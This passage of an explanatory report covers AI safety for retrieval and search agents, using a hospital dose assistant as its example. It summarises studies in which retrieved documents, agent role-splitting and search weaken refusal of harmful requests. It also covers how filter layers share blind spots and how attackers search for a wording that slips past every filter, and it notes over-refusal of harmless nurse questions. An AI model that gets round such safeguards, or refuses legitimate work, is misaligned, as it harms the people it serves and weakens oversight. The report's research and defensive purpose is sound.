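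All five models gave harmful answers most often when they had the article containing the answer, and least often when they had random articles. Related articles made Qwen2.5 7B clearly more harmful than it was without documents, and Phi-4 slightly more harmful. Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Ministral 3 were about as harmful with related articles as without documents, or less harmful.

The next table uses a different measure, the percentage of answers that contained the specific harmful information in the reference answer.

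| Model | No documents | Article with the answer | Related articles | Random articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

By this measure, related articles hardly affected Qwen, so much of the extra harm the classifiers detected probably came from other information. One Qwen response contained a statement that the documents lacked the answer, followed by harmful instructions, which fits An and colleagues' second explanation.

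The results with random articles suggest that a long context alone doesn't make a model unsafe. The models often declined only because the articles didn't contain the answer, so the results don't show that irrelevant documents make a model more cautious.

Phi-4 was the safest model with and without documents. Qwen was the third safest without documents but the least safe when given related articles or the answer. A hospital that tested models only without documents could therefore choose poorly.

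### Why the two studies differ

Both studies found that a harmful answer in the documents greatly increases the risk, but their results differ for related but harmless documents. These made Llama 3 8B less safe in the first study but not its close relative Llama 3.1 8B in the second, so the questions and documents probably matter as well as the model. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out related articles that contained even part of the answer, while some of An and colleagues' safe passages may have been partly helpful. The second study also didn't control the number of articles, since models received one in the condition with the answer but usually three in the conditions with related or random articles.

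The studies also define harm differently. An and colleagues' categories include unauthorized legal, financial and medical advice. By that standard, a hospital's AI assistant could break a rule by telling a nurse the maximum dose of fictamol, even though answering such questions is its job. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out specialized advice because whether it is harmful depends so much on context.

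Automated judges add more uncertainty. Llama Guard 2 disagreed with another judge on 15% of answers, which is higher than the 9.2% of Llama 3 8B's answers rated unsafe. Some of the rise to 9.2% could be false alarms, because a model that refuses less often gives the judge more text to flag by mistake.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser measured agreement between their three classifiers with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The three pairs scored 0.47, 0.48 and 0.66. On questions about fraud, ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% of answers and WildGuard 16.2%, probably because none of ShieldGemma's four policies is about fraud. The differences between the four conditions were broadly the same with all three classifiers, so comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the percentages themselves.

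Neither study covers current leading models. The strongest models An and colleagues tested were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested no commercial models because their questions would have violated the providers' terms of service.

### Search agents

A search agent decides whether to search and what to search for. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with the same models in simpler systems. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers to 313 requests from the StrongREJECT test. In the second column, the software always searched for the request and gave the model the results. The last column shows agents after further training that rewarded only correct answers to ordinary questions.

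| Model | No search | Search every time | Agent | Agent trained for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 31.3 | 70.4 | 52.7 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.3 | 51.0 | 27.3 | 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.8 | 17.3 | 7.9 | not tested |
| Mistral-NeMo-Minitron 8B | 1.9 | 11.4 | 11.2 | not tested |

Three of the four models were more harmful as agents than without search, but the 14-billion-parameter model was not. Training agents for accuracy made them more harmful and made them search more. Harmful answers were most common after unsafe search queries, though a model willing to help with a harmful request may also be more willing to make unsafe searches.

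Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* that the loss of safety depends little on what the agent retrieves. In their tests with Llama 3.2 3B, one document was enough to reduce refusals, and retrieving ten documents per search over several rounds made little further difference. Better search, which raised recall at 5 from 17% to 50%, also made little difference. These findings are compatible with the results with random articles, because Yu and colleagues varied the amount of retrieved text and the accuracy of the search but did not test unrelated text.

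Retrieved documents may not be the only cause of weaker refusal. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research Agents Bring Deeper Harm*, found that QwQ-32B failed to refuse 7% of harmful requests by itself and 49% as part of an agent that writes research reports. They attribute the increase partly to the agent splitting a request into tasks for roles such as planner or writer, which makes each step look like ordinary work. According to *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026), it is still unclear which parts of an agent's context weaken refusal.

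The strongest models in these agent studies are from 2025. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave models a web address and a tool for opening it. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 opened the page for 21% to 44% of harmful requests, compared with 93% to 99% of harmless ones. Opening a page does no harm in itself, so the researchers also judged the answers. The overall rate of harm has two parts:

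$$P(\text{harm})=P(\text{open})\,P(\text{harm}\mid\text{open})+P(\text{not open})\,P(\text{harm}\mid\text{not open})$$

Llama 3.1 8B opened the page for 70.3% of harmful requests and gave harmful answers to 60.1% of those. It gave no harmful answers without opening the page, so its overall rate was 42%. Mistral 7B opened the page for only 7.8% of the requests, but its overall rate of harmful answers was 67%. It gave most of them without opening the page, and a test limited to answers based on the page would have missed these.

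For these tests, Nawal and colleagues chose pages that would help with the harmful request, so their rates don't measure the effect of harmless pages. The same team's earlier paper, *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026), warns that even pages that look benign or promote safety can lead to harmful answers, and that a cited source can make such an answer look well grounded.

### Refusal and missing information

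Suppose the hospital tests its assistant with 100 harmful requests. The assistant refuses 60, replies "The handbook does not say" to 30 and answers 10. If the hospital counts both kinds of reply as refusals, the refusal rate is 90%. If the hospital later adds a toxicology manual that covers the 30 requests the handbook didn't, the assistant could give harmful answers to as many as 40.

To avoid this mistake, the hospital can run the test with the answer in the context, so that any refusal reflects unwillingness rather than missing information. Indira Saravanan and Fraser also had a language model sort refusals by reason, and it agreed with human annotators about 85% of the time. Most disagreements were over replies that said the information was missing and then answered anyway, which the language model counted as refusals but the annotators did not.

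A model can also appear safe because it reads passages poorly. In An and colleagues' study, Gemma 7B was one of the safest models when given passages, but it also refused 22.2% of harmless questions whose answers were in them. It often responded, incorrectly, that the passages contained nothing relevant.

Refusals for safety and refusals for lack of knowledge also differ inside the model. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, trained probes on the internal states of six models. Probes trained to detect requests refused for safety also detected questions beyond the model's knowledge, with 80% to 86% accuracy. Probes trained on questions beyond the model's knowledge detected safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy (guessing would give 50%). This suggests that a model's readiness to admit ignorance is a poor guide to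 whether it will refuse harmful requests.

Refusal rates can also understate safety. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o mini's refusal rate fell from 96% to 85% when it had access to Wikipedia, but its average safety score fell only from 4.93 to 4.76 out of 5, so many of the new answers were probably harmless. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training that aims for harmless answers by teaching a model to respond to some sensitive requests with general guidance but no operational detail.

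*Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) examines how harmful retrieved text can also make a model refuse a harmless question. For example, a model could refuse to tell a nurse how to treat an overdose because the retrieved passage describes lethal doses.

### Remedies

The hospital can't remove everything about overdoses from the handbook, because nurses need it. Filters did little in Zhan and colleagues' tests. For the 7-billion-parameter agent trained for accuracy, blocking unsafe searches reduced harmful answers on StrongREJECT from 36.3% to 31.1%, and removing unsafe documents reduced them only to 35.2%. Safety warnings in prompts helped somewhat more in Nawal and colleagues' tests. They reduced the share of harmful requests for which models opened the page by an average of 14 percentage points, but even with the strongest warnings, models opened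 it for 6% to 72% of harmful requests, depending on the model.

An and colleagues recommend safety training with documents in the context but did not test it. Zhan and colleagues did something similar by training agents on a mixture of ordinary questions and harmful requests. For a harmful request, an unsafe answer lost 1.5 points and a safe one earned 1 to 4 points, depending on how helpful it was. Each safe search query also earned a little, and each unsafe one lost a little. The 7-billion-parameter agent's share of harmful answers fell from 36.3% to 0.2%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. The 3-billion-parameter agent still gave harmful answers 15.0% of the time, down from 63.5%. The same model judged the answers in training and in the tests, so some of the improvement may come from learning that judge's preferences. The agents searched only a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so the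 results may not hold on the open web.

Training without documents or tools is less dependable. Nawal and colleagues trained seven models on 80 written refusals and 80 harmless replies. Afterwards, three of the models opened the page for far fewer harmful requests but still opened it for at least 95% of harmless ones. Two others stopped opening pages even for harmless requests. A written refusal also doesn't guarantee safe behaviour. Before this training, the models refused in words in about a third of the cases where they opened the page for a harmful request.

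Ordinary tests can also miss weaknesses in a model's safety. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) found that a Qwen model trained to search refused harmful requests about as often as the original, 92.5% against 91.8%. But under the same simple changes to the prompt, it was much less safe than the original. Training that penalized internal states associated with harmful searches restored the original level of safety without reducing accuracy.

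A cheaper option for the hospital is to show the model each request without documents first, and to search only if the model doesn't refuse. Without passages, Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers to only 0.3% of An and colleagues' questions, so this step could stop many of the requests that the model would answer if it had documents. It would not stop requests that seem harmful only once the model has read the documents, and it might block nurses with legitimate questions about overdoses. The hospital should test it on both kinds of request.

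## What a safety assurance argument needs

After the hospital measures how often its assistant gives wrong doses or helps with harmful requests, it must decide whether the results are good enough to let nurses use the assistant. Safety assurance is the work of justifying that decision. Engineers often do this with a safety case, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines as a documented, structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context.

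### Claims, arguments and evidence

In a safety case, a claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. The evidence is a set of facts, such as test results, and the argument is the reasoning for why those facts support the claim. For example, the hospital might claim that its search never returns last year's fictamol entry. The evidence could be a daily log of the editions in the index, and the argument would be that a search can't return an entry the index doesn't contain.

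Safety cases come from fields such as aerospace, rail and nuclear power, where engineers build a system to a precise specification and the same inputs produce the same outputs. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover what a language model can do only after training it, and that its behaviour varies with the prompt. A safety case for an AI system therefore has to rely more on testing and statistics.

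Interest in safety cases has grown since 2024. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute has written templates, such as one for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. *Safety Cases* (2024), an early paper, rates possible arguments by how practical they are, how much confidence they could give and whether they would work for very powerful systems. No argument gets the highest rating on all three. Most of this work is about the dangers of the most capable models, whereas a hospital needs a safety case for one application.

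A safety assurance argument depends on a stated use. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, argue that nobody can assure an AI system's safety without considering its intended use, because the acceptable level of harm differs between, for example, a school and a hospital. The stated use also determines which test questions are representative. An assistant that is safe on adult wards could be dangerous on a children's ward, where doses often depend on body weight.

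A skeleton of the hospital's case might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Stated use | Nurses on adult wards look up maximum daily doses in the current handbook |
| Main claim | At most 1 answer in 1,000 leads a nurse to accept a dose above the patient's limit |
| Argument | This can happen only if one of a list of premises fails, and together they fail rarely enough |
| Evidence | Reviews of the handbook, tests of each premise and of the whole system, and records from daily use |
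| Outside the case | Children's wards, choosing a drug, and any change to a prescription |

The hospital also has to justify the figure of 1 in 1,000. It could compare the assistant with nurses who use the printed handbook, but it would first have to measure how often those nurses make mistakes. Lee and colleagues warn that the existing systems used for such comparisons were often never formally certified. The full case would also need claims about other harms, such as doses that are too low, leaks of patient data and help with poisoning.

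### From a grounded answer to an unharmed patient

An answer can match the handbook and still lead to an overdose. The table lists the other premises a safety argument needs, with evidence that could support each one.

| Premise | How it could fail | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The handbook is correct | A misprint gives 400 mg | Two pharmacists check each entry against the manufacturer's data |
| The handbook is current | The index still contains last year's entry | A daily comparison of the index with the published edition |
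| The handbook is complete | The entry omits the kidney limit | A review by specialists, and a log of questions it couldn't answer |
| The system has the facts about the patient | The nurse doesn't mention kidney disease | Tests with incomplete questions and with real record formats |
| The search finds the right passages | It returns only the usual limit | Recall, measured separately for exceptions |
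| The answer follows from the passages | The model applies the usual limit to a kidney patient | Answers labelled by pharmacists, and the checker's measured error rates |
| The nurse understands the answer | The nurse reads "20 mg a day" as 20 mg per dose | Observation of nurses working through simulated cases |

Tests of groundedness mostly concern the sixth premise.

If premise $i$ fails for a share $p_i$ of questions, then

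$$P(\text{at least one premise fails})\leq p_1+p_2+\cdots+p_7$$

This holds whether or not the failures are independent. If each premise fails for 0.1% of questions, the total could be as high as 0.7%, seven times the hospital's target. To guarantee the target this way, the hospital would have to keep the average failure rate per premise below about 0.014%.

Wind, Nguyen and colleagues measured part of this chain in radiology in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026). They gave 34 models 200 multiple-choice questions with different kinds of supporting text. A high-risk error is a wrong answer that could plausibly lead to serious harm, delay or mismanagement. A confident dangerous error is a risky wrong answer that the model gives consistently when asked repeatedly. The table shows average percentages.

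| Text supplied | Correct | High-risk errors | Confident dangerous errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| Explanation by a clinician | 94.1 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Same explanation plus one distracting sentence | 92.5 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Results of a single search | 76.0 | 9.6 | 5.7 |
| Report from a search in several steps | 78.1 | 10.3 | 8.0 |

The clinicians knew the right answers when they wrote the explanations, so 94.1% is closer to an upper limit than to a realistic target. Good text improved results by 20.6 points, but a single search improved them by only 2.5. In this test, most of the shortfall came from supplying the wrong text. Even with the right text, 2.6% of answers were high-risk errors.

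Searching in several steps made the answers slightly more accurate than a single search, but it didn't reduce high-risk errors. The hospital should therefore count high-risk errors separately. The researchers tested only models they ran themselves, and stronger commercial models might do better.

The errors were also concentrated in the 15 worst questions, which accounted for at least a third of all high-risk errors when the models had no supporting text. On each of these questions, between 53% and 97% of the models made a high-risk error without that text.

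### How many tests are enough

Suppose the assistant fails on a share $p$ of questions. The chance that it passes $n$ independent tests without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, statisticians set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true rate were higher than this, a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance.

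| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

A single failure in 3,000 tests raises the bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%, so the hospital would miss its target. If a pharmacist needs five minutes to judge each answer, 3,000 tests take 250 hours and 300,000 take 25,000 hours. Direct testing can therefore support a claim of 1 in 1,000, but is hardly practical for a claim of 1 in 100,000. At 200 questions a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would still mean one failure every five days on average.

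The bound applies only to questions like those in the test. If 300 of the 3,000 questions are about patients with kidney disease, a run with no failures can bound the failure rate for that group no lower than 1%. The conformal guarantees described earlier have the same limitation.

The grading also has to be right. If the graders overlook one failure in five, the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.125%. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) cites an expert review that found annotation errors in 52.8% of the items in one published test of database queries and 62.8% of a sample from another. Correcting the errors changed the ranking of the systems.

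If the assistant fails some tests and the developers fix the causes, they need new questions for the next run, because passing the old ones may show only that they fixed those cases.

### What a second filter adds

Combining several filters can lower the failure rate with fewer tests. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that very high safety usually requires this, because no single technique is reliable enough. But according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), everyone recommends layers without saying how much each one contributes.

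The value of a second filter depends on how it performs on the bad answers that the first one misses:

$$P(\text{both miss})=P(\text{first misses})\times P(\text{second misses}\mid\text{first misses})$$

Suppose each of two filters misses 10% of bad answers. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of bad answers get past both. If the second filter misses half of what the first misses, 5% do. Each filter misses 10% in both cases, so testing them separately can't show how many bad answers get past both.

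*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested this with 560 agent actions that should be blocked, such as deleting a production database. One filter used 174 fixed patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Missed by both if independent | Missed by both in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns and a model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
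| Two models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang converts these results into the number of independent filters that would do equally well, which is about 1.3 for two models and about 2.1 for patterns plus a model. The 1.3% miss rate comes from only seven missed actions, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 2.6%.

Other studies also suggest that different models make similar mistakes. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than chance would predict, and a majority vote among five of them improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their failures had been independent. Wind and colleagues found that all three models in a group chose the same wrong answer for about 6% of questions.

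A filter's accuracy on its own is also a poor guide to what it adds to other checks. When Yang extended the set of patterns, the pattern filter's miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the filter caught nothing new in combination with three model judges. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the actions by itself but caught a few that the judges missed.

The hospital also has to decide how to count answers that a filter sends to a person for review. Yang reversed five conclusions by counting these answers as misses instead of catches. The answers should count as catches only if a pharmacist actually reviews them before a nurse acts on them.

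### Testing the whole system

A safe model with safe documents can still give unsafe answers, so the hospital needs to test the whole process, from the nurse's question to what the nurse understands. Wind and colleagues attribute 45% of the variation in high-risk errors to the kind of text supplied and only 8% to the model family. A supplier's test results for a model are therefore weak evidence about a hospital's system.

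Testing the whole system also avoids adding up seven separate bounds, because 3,000 tests without a failure bound the combined failure rate directly. For the first three premises, this works only if graders check answers against something other than the handbook, since otherwise they would mark an answer that repeats a misprint as correct. Separate tests of each premise still help find the cause of a failure.

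The test should also cover sequences of requests. François and colleagues give the example of a banking agent that makes three transfers of $9,999 to avoid a check on a single transfer of $30,000. Similarly, a filter that examines each reply separately could approve 20 mg of fictamol for a kidney patient in the morning and another 20 mg in the evening, for a total of twice the daily limit.

### Attackers who look for the failures

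The formula for clean runs assumes that failures occur at random, but an attacker searches for them. Suppose one wording in 100,000 gets past every filter. The hospital's 3,000 random tests would probably miss it, but an attacker who found it could use it every time. Yang warns that the results above give no assurance against attackers who adapt. Even without an attacker, the patterns missed 52.9% of the actions in a set drawn from areas they weren't written for.

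The safety case should state who might attack the assistant and what access they would have. Testers who know how the defences work can then try to break them within a fixed amount of time. Failing to break them is useful evidence, but it doesn't establish a failure rate, since a better attacker might succeed. Limits on what an attack could achieve support the hospital's case more firmly. For example, no prompt can make the assistant change prescriptions if it has no means of doing so.

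### Monitoring and incident records

Nurses may start asking questions that the tests didn't include, so the hospital has to keep measuring. Suppose a pharmacist checks 100 randomly chosen answers every week, and the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1%. The chance of seeing at least one failure in the first week is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx63\%$$

and after three weeks it is about 95%. A return to 0.1% would be much harder to confirm, because it would take 3,000 clean checks, or 30 weeks. The pharmacist can also check the riskiest answers, but should keep those results separate because they don't represent ordinary use.

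Incident reports can reveal failures that no one thought to test for. François and colleagues recommend involving a wide range of people in reporting, since developers often miss problems that appear in real use. For each incident, the hospital should record the question, the retrieved passages, the versions of all components, each filter's result and the reply the nurse saw. Engineers can then replay the failure and add it to the tests. But the number of reports is a poor measure of the failure rate, because nurses can't report errors they don't notice.

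### Retesting after changes

Evidence about one version of a system may not apply to the next. The hospital can decide in advance what each kind of change requires.

| Change | Possible new failure | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| New handbook edition | A new table layout separates a dose from its heading | Search, and questions about every changed entry |
| New model | It follows exceptions less reliably or refuses fewer harmful requests | The whole system |
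| New filter rule | It blocks a correct warning about overdoses | All the filters together |
| New ward | Patients need different limits | The stated use and every premise |

Changes can also happen without the hospital's knowledge. Lee and colleagues note that suppliers may update a model outside the control of the organization that relies on it. In Yang's study, 50 of 112 batches sent to one commercial model went to a different version from the one requested. For 36 of those batches, the only sign of the switch was a field recording which model had answered each call. The hospital's software should read that field and withhold answers from any version the hospital hasn't tested.

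### What openness adds and costs

If the hospital runs an open-weight model on its own computers, it decides when the version changes. Open-source filters also let outside experts inspect the rules. François and colleagues add that developers can't calculate some standard measures of a filter if a commercial service returns only a verdict, without a probability. If the hospital can see the probabilities, it can set its own threshold.

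Openness also helps with traceability, which means documenting every component and data source so that people can trace a fault to its origin. François and colleagues describe this as established practice for safety-critical systems. Public weights provide only part of this traceability, because they don't reveal what the training data contained.

The main objection to open models and filters is that attackers can download them and rehearse attacks in private. One reply is that keeping a model closed gives limited protection, since attacks developed on one model often work on similar ones. François and colleagues also quote the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which reports a consensus among security experts that open-sourcing security tools helps defenders more than attackers. This may not fully apply to AI, because a weakness in a trained model can be harder to fix than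 a software bug. The hospital can keep its own thresholds and rules private, but its safety case shouldn't depend on their secrecy.

Another drawback is that volunteers may abandon an open-source project, and a model that never changes doesn't improve. The hospital can keep running an abandoned tool or pay someone to maintain it, which isn't possible when a company shuts down a closed service, but this takes staff and money. Open models also often lack the content filters that commercial services build in, so the hospital has to add and test its own.

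### The Columbia Convening and ROOST

More than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists discussed these problems at the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, held in San Francisco on November 19, 2024. Mozilla and Columbia University organized and funded the meeting. They had earlier coordinated an open letter that called openness an antidote rather than a poison, so they weren't neutral about its benefits. Nevertheless, their report, by François and colleagues, lists many gaps in the open tools:

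- Developers lacked practical guidance on choosing and combining filters.
- Most filters based on language models handled only English or a few languages, and few covered anything other than text.
- There was no standard way to compare filters, so developers had to run their own tests.
- Most safety tests used single, fixed questions instead of conversations.
- Few tools monitored systems after release.
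- Many defences against jailbreaks and hidden instructions were research prototypes.

The participants also wanted filters that developers could adapt to their own policies. There has been some progress since then, including gpt-oss-safeguard, which applies a written policy, and BabelSafe, which compares filters across languages. But even gpt-oss-safeguard missed many of BabelSafe's disguised requests.

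Columbia and Mozilla also launched ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), which develops and distributes open-source safety software. The tools that François and colleagues described in April 2025 included software for matching known images of child abuse, and consoles where staff review and report harmful content. These tools address serious problems for online platforms, but they don't help a hospital test whether a dose follows from a handbook entry. A review console could perhaps be adapted for pharmacists who check flagged answers.

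### Official requirements

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its Generative AI Profile in July 2024. It accompanies NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, and both are voluntary. The profile suggests, for example, checking the sources and citations in a system's output before and after release. It also advises against judging a system's abilities from narrow or anecdotal tests.

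The European Union's AI Act is binding and sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, govern their data, keep technical documentation and logs, and make human oversight possible. They must also achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and security, monitor the system after release, and report serious incidents. A good safety case would contain much of the evidence that a provider meets these requirements, but the Act doesn't require one by that name or set a maximum failure rate.

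Whether the hospital's assistant is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose. The International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices* explains that software is high-risk if it is a medical device and needs an independent conformity assessment. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that only the narrow group of medical devices that manufacturers can certify themselves may be exempt. An assistant that calculates a limit from a patient's record seems more likely to be a medical device than one that only searches a handbook.

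AI can also count as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, excludes from this category systems intended solely for purposes such as user assistance or convenience. The provider determines the intended purpose, so the stated use matters in law as well as in a safety case.

The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. It also postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards for meeting them were late. The new dates are in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*:

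| Rules | Application date |
|---|---|
| Transparency duties, such as telling people they are dealing with AI | August 2, 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, for example in employment or education | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

The law firm Cobalt points out that the first of these dates did not move. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment was mostly cosmetic and mainly bought time. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* describes a separate Commission proposal that would remove medical devices from the default scope of the high-risk rules, although the Commission could later apply specific requirements to them.

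A hospital that assembles its own assistant may have more duties than one that buys a finished product. Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that an organization takes on a provider's obligations if it substantially modifies another company's AI system or repurposes it for a high-risk use. Turning a general chatbot into a dose assistant could qualify, and the hospital would then have to produce the required evidence itself.
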